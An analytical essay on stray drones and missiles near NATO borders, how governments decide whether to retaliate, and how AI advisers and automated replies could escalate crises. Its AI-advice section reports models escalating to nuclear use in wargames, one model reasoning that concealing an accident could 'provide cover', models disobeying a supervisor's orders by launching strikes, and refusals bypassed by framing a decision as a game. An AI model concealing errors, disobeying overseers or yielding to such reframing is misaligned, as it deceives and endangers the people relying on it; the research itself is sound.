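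The Russian version is the most dangerous because Russia has threatened to act on it. In May its UN ambassador said that Ukraine planned to launch drones from Latvia and other Baltic states, and that Russia would retaliate. Some stray drones enter Baltic airspace and then leave it. If one flew out of Latvia and hit a Russian port, a Russian radar operator could take it as proof that Latvia had allowed the launch. A Baltic security official told Reuters that the threats were meant mainly for Russians at home. That may be true, but Moscow will find it harder to ignore such a strike after making them.

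Over the following months the responses became more routine:

- On 14 August a NATO fighter shot down a drone over eastern Latvia. Officials said that Russian jamming had knocked it off course and did not treat it as an attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO fighter, one drone, one district* (2026).
- On 1 September a drone flew towards the Estonian city of Narva. Estonia activated its air defences and NATO scrambled Turkish jets, but the drone turned back before the border. Another entered Estonia half an hour later, and the jets did not fire at that one either, as Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, reports.
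- On 18 October a drone crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car, but the person inside was unharmed. Ukraine apologised the same day and offered to share information. Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) adds that public alerts were late because the military was still checking whether the threat was real.
- In November at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states in one night, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. On the 27th one briefly entered Latvia, and the military could not say where it came from (Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

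Some Ukrainian long-range drones now use AI to recognise terrain or targets, but nobody has shown that the drones in these incidents did. Jamming alone is enough to explain most of the incidents.

### Three cruise missiles

On 20 November 2026 three Russian missiles came down in south-eastern Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. They caused no casualties or damage, and Poland asked for more NATO forces, according to NV's *Russian Kh-101 missile and jet drone land in eastern Poland* (2026). Officials first thought that one was a drone, but prosecutors examined the debris and concluded that all three were Kh-101 cruise missiles. These follow a programmed route and can check their position against stored maps and images, but they have no known AI. Russia had not commented two days later, according to DeCamp's *Polish Prosecutors Say Three Russian Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Fell in Poland* (2026).

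The missiles fell about 35 km from an exercise by European troops preparing for a possible postwar mission to Ukraine. Tusk thought they were probably an intentional provocation. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, was more certain and argued that Russia wanted to deter support for Ukraine and test NATO's response (NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026)). Another Kh-101 had fallen in the Lublin region on 30 July, reportedly 80 km inside Poland. A political analyst interviewed in 24 Канал's *Не верю в случайность* (2026) did not believe that was an accident either.

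Russia fired an estimated 72 Kh-101s that night, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Russian missiles that fell in Poland were only weeks old*. If each had an independent 1% chance of straying into Poland, three or more would do so on only about one such night in 28. If the chance were 4% each, three or more would stray on more than half of such nights, but Kh-101s would then land in Poland far more often than they do. Separate random faults are therefore an unlikely explanation.

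A shared fault is more plausible. Meduza's *All three ‘flying objects’ that fell in Poland* (2026) reports that the missiles were made at the same plant near Moscow in the same quarter of 2026, so they could have had the same defect. Jamming on one part of the route could also have affected all three. But Russia seems to fire its missiles within weeks of making them, so many of the other 69, which did not end up in Poland, probably came from the same batch.

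NATO held emergency talks and sent a surveillance plane. Poland wants to go further and shoot down missiles and drones while they are still over Ukraine, but Rutte said on 1 December that there was "no consensus" on this, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). Shooting them down there would protect Poles better, but it would also mean firing at some that would have turned away by themselves. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* that a few days after the missiles fell, Poland's military authorised shooting down a Russian drone, then held fire because the drone turned east.

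### What decided the outcome

| Case | Role of autonomy or AI | Deaths | Response of the state responsible | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Automated tracking, no AI; people chose to fire | 290 | Admitted the error the same day | Court case and compensation |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Self-steering missile, no AI | 0 | Admitted it after two days | Protests |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Radar-guided missile, no AI | 2 | Denied it at first | A brief alert |
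| Poland, September 2025 | Programmed route, no known AI | 0 | Denied it | Article 4 talks and a new NATO mission |
| Lithuania, October 2026 | Probably a programmed route; AI unknown | 0 | Apologised the same day | Questions about late alerts |
| Poland, November 2026 | Programmed route, no known AI | 0 | No comment in the first two days | Emergency NATO talks |

The number of deaths does not predict the response well. The 2025 drones killed nobody but led to a new NATO mission, while the two deaths at Przewodów led to almost no response once the missile turned out to be Ukrainian. Deaths probably matter more between enemies. If the November 2026 missiles had landed among the European troops, NATO would have found it much harder to respond with only a surveillance plane.

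Existing hostility seems to have mattered most to how states reacted. Iraq's attack on the USS *Stark* and the US shootdown of Iran Air 655 happened 14 months apart in the same waters, and both attackers quickly said they had made a mistake. The United States believed Iraq because it wanted good relations with it, but Iran did not believe the United States. Prompt admission seems to have helped in the Lithuanian case, but Lithuania already supported Ukraine and would probably have forgiven a slower apology. In 2022 Pakistan showed restraint before India had admitted anything.

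A high state of alert makes the original mistake more likely, as it did on the *Vincennes*, and leaves less time to correct it. Pakistan's forces were not expecting an attack in March 2022, which made it somewhat easier for them to notice that the missile made no sense. Restraint can also reflect weakness. Iran could not have won a fight with the US Navy in 1988, and a more powerful victim might have responded differently. The machines that strayed also had no crew, and players in wargames have been more willing to overlook the loss of a drone than the loss of a pilot.

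### More autonomous weapons

Much of this should apply whether or not AI is steering the machine. The victim state will still judge intent mainly from its relations with the sender, and independent tracking data will still be better evidence than the sender's account.

States may soon be unable to blame jamming when their drones stray. Armed forces are adding AI navigation to drones largely so that they can fly without satellite signals. These drones should stray less often, but when one does cross a border, the neighbouring state will have more reason to think that somebody sent it deliberately.

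States may also find it harder to explain accidents involving AI. India eventually traced its accident to a few connectors and three officers. A navy whose drone had misread an unfamiliar coastline might have no better explanation than that the software did something unexpected in conditions nobody had tested. Detailed logs could support this account, but they would also reveal how the drone finds its targets, and few armed forces would share that with a rival.

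The cases are least informative about weapons that choose when to fire. The crew of the *Vincennes* had a correct reading and ignored it, so a machine acting on that reading might not have shot down the airliner. But Pakistan held back in 2022 because people thought the launch looked odd, and an automated system would have held back only if its designers had foreseen such a launch.

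## Why governments retaliate or let an accident pass

In March 2022, Pakistan reportedly prepared to retaliate for India's stray missile, then held back before India had explained the launch. Its leaders had to judge whether India had fired deliberately and whether retaliating would leave Pakistan better off. These judgements are easy to confuse. A government may ignore an act it is sure was deliberate, or feel it must respond to one it suspects was an accident.

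Whether retaliation benefits a government on average depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the act was deliberate. Let g be what the government gains by answering a deliberate attack, for instance by deterring the next one or satisfying voters, after allowing for the risk that the rival hits back. Let w be the harm of retaliating against a state that only made a mistake. Retaliation benefits the government on average if p × g > (1 − p) × w, or p > w / (g + w). The numbers in the table are invented.

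| Possible response | g | w | How sure of intent the government must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike after the quiet loss of a drone | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| Air strike after a public incident with deaths | 12 | 18 | 60% |
| Small cyber operation after the quiet loss of a drone | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Deaths and publicity can make retaliation more likely without changing the evidence about intent. A mild response usually requires less certainty about intent than a harsh one. But if the rival would hit back so hard that the government would gain nothing by responding, even complete certainty does not make the response worthwhile. Leaders do not work this out numerically, and anger probably affects both how likely they think it is that the act was deliberate and what they expect to gain by responding.

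### Judging whether it was meant

People tend to see harm as intended. *Inferring Intentions from Consequences* (Chu, Holmes and Traven, 2021) reports two survey experiments on conduct in war. People were more likely to call an action intentional if its results were morally bad than if they were good, even though the action was otherwise identical. How much harm a stray drone does is mostly luck, but if one drone lands in a field and another with the same fault hits a school, the second will look more deliberate.

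Whether a government retaliates also depends on its beliefs about the rival. *Motivated causal judgments and responsibility for civilian casualties in military conflicts* reports two experiments with representative samples in Poland, where the public strongly supports Ukraine. Respondents read about attacks that killed civilians, and held the attackers more responsible if they were Russian than if they were Ukrainian. Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that leaders see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. A minister who knows how chaotic their own armed forces are may still assume that the other side chose where its drone flew.

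Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) argue in *Can you have it both ways?* that victims of an attack are more likely to be angry, and that angry people want someone to blame and feel sure on thin evidence. A government may therefore think its case is proven while its allies are still asking for evidence. The researchers gave 402 people a story about a terrorist attack and compared the reactions of people from the target country with those of outsiders. The experiment was about who carried out the attack, not whether they meant to, but anger probably affects both judgments in a similar way.

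Some acts are ambiguous even to a calm observer. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a nuclear-armed state could mistake cyber espionage for an attack on its nuclear forces. In a simulation with AI models, quoted in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, accidents happen at random, and only the side responsible knows they are accidents.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

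When a state loses a drone, usually no one dies. To see how much this matters, Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan a response to a crisis. In the fictional scenario, Katunia had a territorial dispute with its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally, and had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

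All three teams that had lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the teams that had lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred protests at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Some players joked about the loss, which suggests it had not made them angry. But they didn't want to ignore it, because they thought Katunia might then shoot at something with people in it.

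Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If exactly three teams would have proposed strikes no matter what they had lost, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, of giving those three the crewed plane.

The crew always died in the games, so the games could not separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of having a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about the loss of a drone or a crewed aircraft, and varied whether the pilot died, survived in captivity or came home. Officers chose from five responses, from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they favoured harsher responses after losing a crewed aircraft than after losing a drone, even when the pilot survived.

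Two shootdowns in 2015 offer a rough comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The pilot's death was probably part of the reason for the harsher response, but Russia could also disown a drone much more easily than a pilot.

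Deaths do not always lead to retaliation. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people on board. President Richard Nixon sent a large naval force to the region but ordered no strike.

Drones may also make incidents more common. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes a later book in which the same researcher argues that states are more willing to use drones in disputes because losing one puts less pressure on them to retaliate. Each incident is then less dangerous, but a state with few drones may lose patience after several losses.

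In all these cases, the harm was done to the machine. If a drone instead strays into another country and causes damage, the response will depend more on what it hits. The experiments give no reason to expect restraint if it kills people.

### Retaliation for cyberattacks

In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks. Respondents were considerably less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the attacks were about equally large. Schneider's 2018 slides for NSI, an American research company, describe what appears to be the same design, with nine scenarios of an attack on a power plant that varied the weapon and the effects, such as economic damage or loss of life.

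The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an experiment with 800 people recruited online. About 52% chose to de-escalate a cyber crisis, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% chose to go on the offensive. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) also expect military responses to cyber incidents to be rare, because cyber operations can do only limited harm.

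The barrier looks weaker if a cyberattack causes casualties. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point how they would respond to an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was Iran's army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no stated sponsor. A third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force.

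By Sukin and Hedgecock's measure, 40.7% of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because an armed attack leaves fewer ways to escalate. But chance doesn't explain the whole pattern, since 54% of cadets who read about a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group chose to escalate, compared with the 43% expected from random choices.

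The cadets were also less willing to use force against a state that had acted through a group it sponsored. When Iran's army was responsible for the attack, 27% wanted to attack Iran with physical force. When the attacker was a group that Iran sponsored, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets in that condition thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that a deniable attack makes escalation more likely but keeps it milder. This fits the rule above, since weaker evidence can justify a small response.

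A crisis is more dangerous when the states involved have nuclear weapons. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equal rival. Teams were randomly assigned to one of four conditions. Some had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, some knew that their own system was vulnerable, some had both conditions, and some had neither.

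Fear did not lead the vulnerable teams to use nuclear weapons first. This is some evidence against CSET's deliberate route, in which a government strikes because it can no longer trust its own systems. The riskiest behaviour came from players who were overconfident about their ability to hack the rival, which encouraged them to put nuclear forces on alert and launch aggressive campaigns against the rival's arsenal. Some players also tried to protect a vulnerable system by letting lower-level commanders or automated systems launch weapons, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

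### The strike on Iran in June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, and Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. Relations were already bad because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear deal and the United States blamed Iran for attacks on two tankers the week before.

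Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they had shot the drone down to send a message. Trump still offered them an excuse, telling reporters that he found it hard to believe the act was intentional and that a general or somebody else had probably made a mistake. He also said that "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

That night American forces prepared to strike three Iranian sites. By his own account, Trump called off the strike ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he said was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead. John Bolton, the national security adviser, later wrote that he had never seen a president do anything as irrational as calling off the strike. An Iranian commander claimed to have spared a crewed American plane near the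 drone, and Trump praised Iran for doing so.

The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) concludes that the shootdown did not start a wider war because the Global Hawk was a drone. That is probably too strong, since Trump had also promised to keep out of wars in the Middle East and was about to run for re-election. But American policy did change six months later, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor on 27 December. The United States bombed the militia it blamed and, after a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. The embassy attack also played a part, so the contractor's death cannot fully explain the change.

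The outcome in June 2019 matched Lin-Greenberg's games, but none of the drone teams proposed a strike, whereas real officials prepared one and came within minutes of carrying it out. The officials took more risks than the players, although Lin-Greenberg warns that the reverse may happen because players have nothing at stake. The officials had a long quarrel with Iran and a reputation to protect, while the players had just learned of Katunia. The players were also planning for a military commander, not advising a president.

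Experiments are better at showing which facts push people towards retaliation than at predicting what a particular president will do. Even if nine leaders in ten would hold back after losing a drone, the leader in office might be the one who would retaliate. Surveys of the public mainly show what pressure leaders would face. But the alternatives are not much better. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider said that almost all beliefs about nuclear policy rest on theory.

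### Public threats and private silence

Trump could change his mind partly because he had not publicly promised a particular response. He had written that Iran "made a very big mistake!", but that did not commit him to any action. A specific threat would have exposed him to audience costs, the public disapproval leaders face when they back down. In a 2007 experiment with American adults, the political scientist Michael Tomz found that disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than for one who stayed out from the start.

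A leader can deliberately create penalties for breaking their own commitment so that others believe it, which Patell and Guest (2026) call tying hands in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise of restraint towards a foreign adversary. If they are right, a leader would find a public threat to retaliate harder to back out of than a public promise not to.

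New information can make it easier for a leader to back down. In a 2012 experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president who backed down lost less public support if he said that new information had justified the decision. Evidence that a drone had malfunctioned could provide such a justification, though their experiment did not involve an accident.

Secrecy can prevent pressure to retaliate from building. In September 2007 Israel bombed what was very probably a nuclear reactor in Syria, and did not publicly admit it for more than ten years. Syria said the target was an unused military building. If Israel had boasted about the raid, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would have found it much harder to do nothing. Governments also help each other save face after cyberattacks. Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, cited by Sukin and Hedgecock, found that states chose calming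 responses even when they were confident they knew the attacker.

A false excuse can backfire if the rival has evidence against it. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Washington said it was a weather plane that had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen supply. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet hands. He also suggested that President Dwight Eisenhower might not have known about the flight, an excuse that could have saved their coming summit in Paris. Accepting it would have meant telling Americans that Eisenhower did not control his own spy planes. He took responsibility instead, and the summit collapsed.

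The governments involved can quietly overlook an incident only while they control the information about it. In 2026, companies, journalists and outside researchers revealed many of the incidents involving AI agents, so a government that wanted to overlook one might not have been able to.

### "The machine did it"

If a government says that its machine malfunctioned, both sides can avoid calling the act an attack. The victim's leaders can accept this explanation without fully believing it, as long as their own public finds it plausible. Doing nothing then no longer looks like weakness.

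Some experiments suggest that people shift blame onto machines. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) used three survey experiments to ask a representative sample of Americans about drone mistakes that killed civilians. The more autonomous the drone was, the less people blamed its operator. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found across three studies with 628 participants that people judged machines by the same standards as humans, and that the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

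These results are weak evidence about how disputes between states would unfold. A victim may shift the blame from the individual operator to the government that chose to use the machine. The Polish experiments also suggest that people would be less generous to an enemy.

Blaming the machine for an accident can also make things worse. People are generally less tolerant of mistakes by machines than of mistakes by humans, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. The article's own experiment asked 999 Americans to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone. Support for the autonomous drone rose quickly if it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target, but telling people that military commanders would take responsibility made no clear difference. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries,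 including China and the United States, in January 2026. In every country, weapons that kill without human control had the least support of any military use of AI. A government that says its weapon fired without human control is admitting that it used such a weapon.

Lin-Greenberg separates the victim's wish to punish from its wish to prevent another attack. Although proof of a malfunction may reduce anger, the same software could fail again. India could dismiss three officers after its missile accident, but a government that does not understand why its AI failed can't offer much assurance that the failure won't happen again. Its neighbour may then start shooting down every drone of that type near the border.

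The West Point cadets' leniency towards Iran suggests that the excuse may also help a government that ordered the act, even if it fools few people. Sukin and Hedgecock note that scholars worry about states using military AI to shift blame. Leaders may also fool themselves. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns of "moral insulation", in which confidence scores and technical procedures let leaders feel that the machine authorised a killing. It argues that such gaps in accountability come from institutional choices, not the technology.

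An explanation is more convincing if it comes with a concession that a guilty government would not want to make. A state that was using drones to probe its neighbour's defences would be reluctant to ground them all for a month or let the neighbour inspect the software. An honest state would dislike this too, but it would lose less. Patell and Guest discuss this general idea as costly signals.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a state is less likely to retaliate when the other side blames an accident or an AI system. *Is Morality a Convenience?*, a survey experiment for an April 2026 conference, is among the closest recent work. It examines how a sense of threat affects Americans' views of who is responsible for civilian deaths in wars that involve AI. Researchers could test the question directly, and fairly easily, by telling officers that a foreign drone had killed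 four of their soldiers, varying whether the foreign government blamed human error or an AI fault, and asking how to respond. They would need to include both a friendly country and a hostile one, because the same excuse might work for only one of them.

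## AI advice and automated replies in a crisis

AI can enlarge a government's response to an incident in two ways. It can advise officials to do more than they otherwise would, or software on both sides can respond to each attack before anyone has made a decision. Most of the evidence on advice comes from simulations. There is little evidence on automated replies beyond theory and one well-documented stock market accident.

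### The King's College London games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Territory then shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, and a large enough lead ended the game.

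The program also created accidents. When a model chose a nuclear option, even a threat, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an option up to three steps higher. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew that this was a mistake.

Every game involved nuclear threats or signals by at least one side. Payne reports that tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, occurred in 95% of games, and that 76% reached threats against cities. The 95% figure may be too high. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same number for threats, and the paper's count of tactical use seems to include every move ranked at or above a limited strike, even threats against cities where nobody fired a weapon. But such threats came before any nuclear strike only three times, so the true figure is probably 80%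 or more.

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most accommodating move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced their violence but still made no concessions. Threats usually failed, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

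Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The win counts in the table exclude each model's game against itself.

| Model | Games at or above a tactical strike | Games at or above a threat against cities | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
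| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It went as far as a tactical strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it wrote on the last turn that it was behind with "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike, and won. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an action that was already extreme, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

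The deadline may not explain all of this, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat meant the overthrow of the losing government. Payne acknowledges the problem but reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline. If deadlines do have this effect, a government that issues an ultimatum could make its rival's ministers and AI advisers more aggressive.

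The accidents in the study most closely resemble a minor incident. They happened in 86% of games, and a model could have told its opponent that a move was unintended, but some models reasoned that staying silent could help them. Claude reasoned that an accident its rival believed was deliberate "may actually provide cover" for nuclear threats it wanted to make anyway. An adviser that reasoned like this might tell a government to keep quiet about a malfunction when a prompt explanation could have ended the matter.

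### Earlier and later tests

The first well-known study of this kind, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a game about a clash between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, but how aggressive they were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to make a decision.

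Better models have not clearly solved the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of twelve later models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and stronger reasoning did not make this less likely.

Other results are more reassuring. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four simulations of real-world crises and compared the models' choices with those made by people. The models made similar choices to people in the first rounds but diverged later. They mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk.

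The largest test is also fairly reassuring about nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, and models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model.

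GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and the King's College games, so different models can't fully explain the different results. Part of the difference arises because each game involved many choices. An average King's game had about 31, counting both players, so if each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably arises because models in the games faced an opponent that kept escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked single questions.

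More worryingly, the models' answers were unstable. The researchers put each question to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). That may partly reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, and the researchers avoid calling it bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by up to eight percentage points, though for most models the effect was small or unclear.

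### Would a government get such advice, and follow it?

The rules of the King's games rewarded escalation by giving territory to whichever side escalated further, and according to the stories, backing down would encourage challengers or drive away allies. Refusing to concede was therefore sensible play, and GPT-5.2 lost every game in which it mostly held back. Real leaders, however, have strong reasons to avoid a war even if they would win it. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation, and tests models on more concrete ones, including a war over Taiwan in 2030.

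*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but will answer if the same decision is a move in an academic game. A minister who asked a commercial chatbot about a real crisis might therefore get a refusal. But military staff regularly play wargames, and an officer could seek an answer by presenting the crisis as a game.

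Prompts can also make models less likely to recommend escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that simple measures by the user reduced escalation. This weakens the claim that AI advice is inherently aggressive. But it also means that whoever sets up the system strongly influences what it recommends, and a defence ministry might prefer a system that recommends force more readily.

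In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models are evidence about models, but reveal little about how human leaders would behave. They also suggest that models escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

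Their first point is right, but it matters less here, because someone worried about AI advice needs to know how models behave. If they are also right about the training data, the same bias could affect advice in a real crisis. The lack of real stakes is a weaker objection to these studies than to human wargames, since a model has nothing to lose in a real crisis either. It might still behave differently if it treated the risk of deaths as real.

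The most important gap is the step from AI advice to action, since no public evidence shows that a leader has escalated a crisis because an AI model recommended it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. According to the study, though, this would not help if standard procedures required officers to trust a system more than it deserved. All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

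In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne agrees that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but says that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. This influence may be hard to notice. Staff officers usually give a leader a short list of options, and a leader who distrusts AI could still choose from a list that a chatbot drafted. The commanders who nearly boarded the Chinese ship did not know they were relying on a chatbot. Unstable answers make this worse, because a chatbot might include a nuclear threat in the list one afternoon and omit it the next, even if the facts have not changed.

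The simulations are good evidence that models can recommend dangerous escalation, but they don't reliably indicate how often models would do so in a real ministry. Newer models have replaced those tested, so a government would have to test its own system many times, using its own instructions.

### When two systems answer each other

Automated replies could enlarge an incident even if each one was only slightly stronger than the attack before it. Suppose an incident does one unit of harm, and each side's system replies by doing *k* times the harm its side just suffered. The *n*th reply then does *k*ⁿ units of harm. Engineers call *k* the gain. Successive replies do more harm if the gain is above one, and die away if it is below one.

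The gain can be above one even if both governments tell their systems to reply in kind. If each system overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20%, every reply meant to be equal is 20% larger than the last. If the two sides have different gains, the product of their gains determines whether the exchange escalates. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Rule | Size of 1st reply | 5th reply | 10th reply | 20th reply |
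|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have a gain of 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |
| Both sides have a gain of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Both have a gain of 1.2, but no reply may exceed 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The victim has a gain of 1.3 and the other side 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

With a gain of 0.8, the exchange fades so quickly that all the blows, including the first, never add up to more than 5. A cap keeps each blow small, but the two sides keep striking each other until somebody stops them. In the last row, the victim's system overreacts every time, but the exchange still dies down because 1.3 × 0.7 is 0.91, which is below 1. So one government can end the spiral if it is restrained enough, without an agreement or any change by the other side.

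Delaying each reply reduces the number of replies before people can intervene, but it does not change the gain. Suppose leaders need an hour to meet and telephone each other, and the gain is 1.2, so each reply is 1.2 times the size of the one before. If each reply takes ten minutes, there is time for six, and the last is about three times the size of the original incident. If each takes one minute, there is time for 60, and the last would be about 56,000 times the size of the original, though in practice both sides would run out of weapons long before then. The delay only helps if somebody uses the time to stop the exchange.

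If AI advisers on both sides regularly recommended replies 20% stronger than the last blow, and leaders accepted them, the exchange would grow as it would with automated replies, but over days instead of minutes, so people would have many more chances to notice.

The model is very crude. It treats harm as a single scale, but a small attack that kills someone may matter more than a large one that only destroys equipment. Nobody has measured the gain of a real military system. Some air defences can already fire at incoming missiles automatically, but their gain is low because they destroy the missile without harming the country that launched it. The danger would be greater if software could also strike the launch site. No government is publicly known to let software order retaliation against another country without human approval.

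### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated systems have already triggered reactions in one another in the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, and it regained most of the sudden loss within half an hour. The temporary losses came to roughly $1 trillion, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*.

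That article calls high-speed trading programs the main driver of the crash, but the regulators' report traced its start to one large sell order, which a program carried out without regard to price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which sped up the fall, and many other traders withdrew. Prosecutors later said that a trader in London had contributed by placing large orders he meant to cancel, to make other traders react. An outsider could similarly try to provoke automated military systems with false signals.

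A short delay helped end the crash. The futures exchange's software paused trading in the main contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Market-wide halts had existed since the 1987 crash, but this fall was too small to trigger them. Regulators therefore added "circuit breakers" for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

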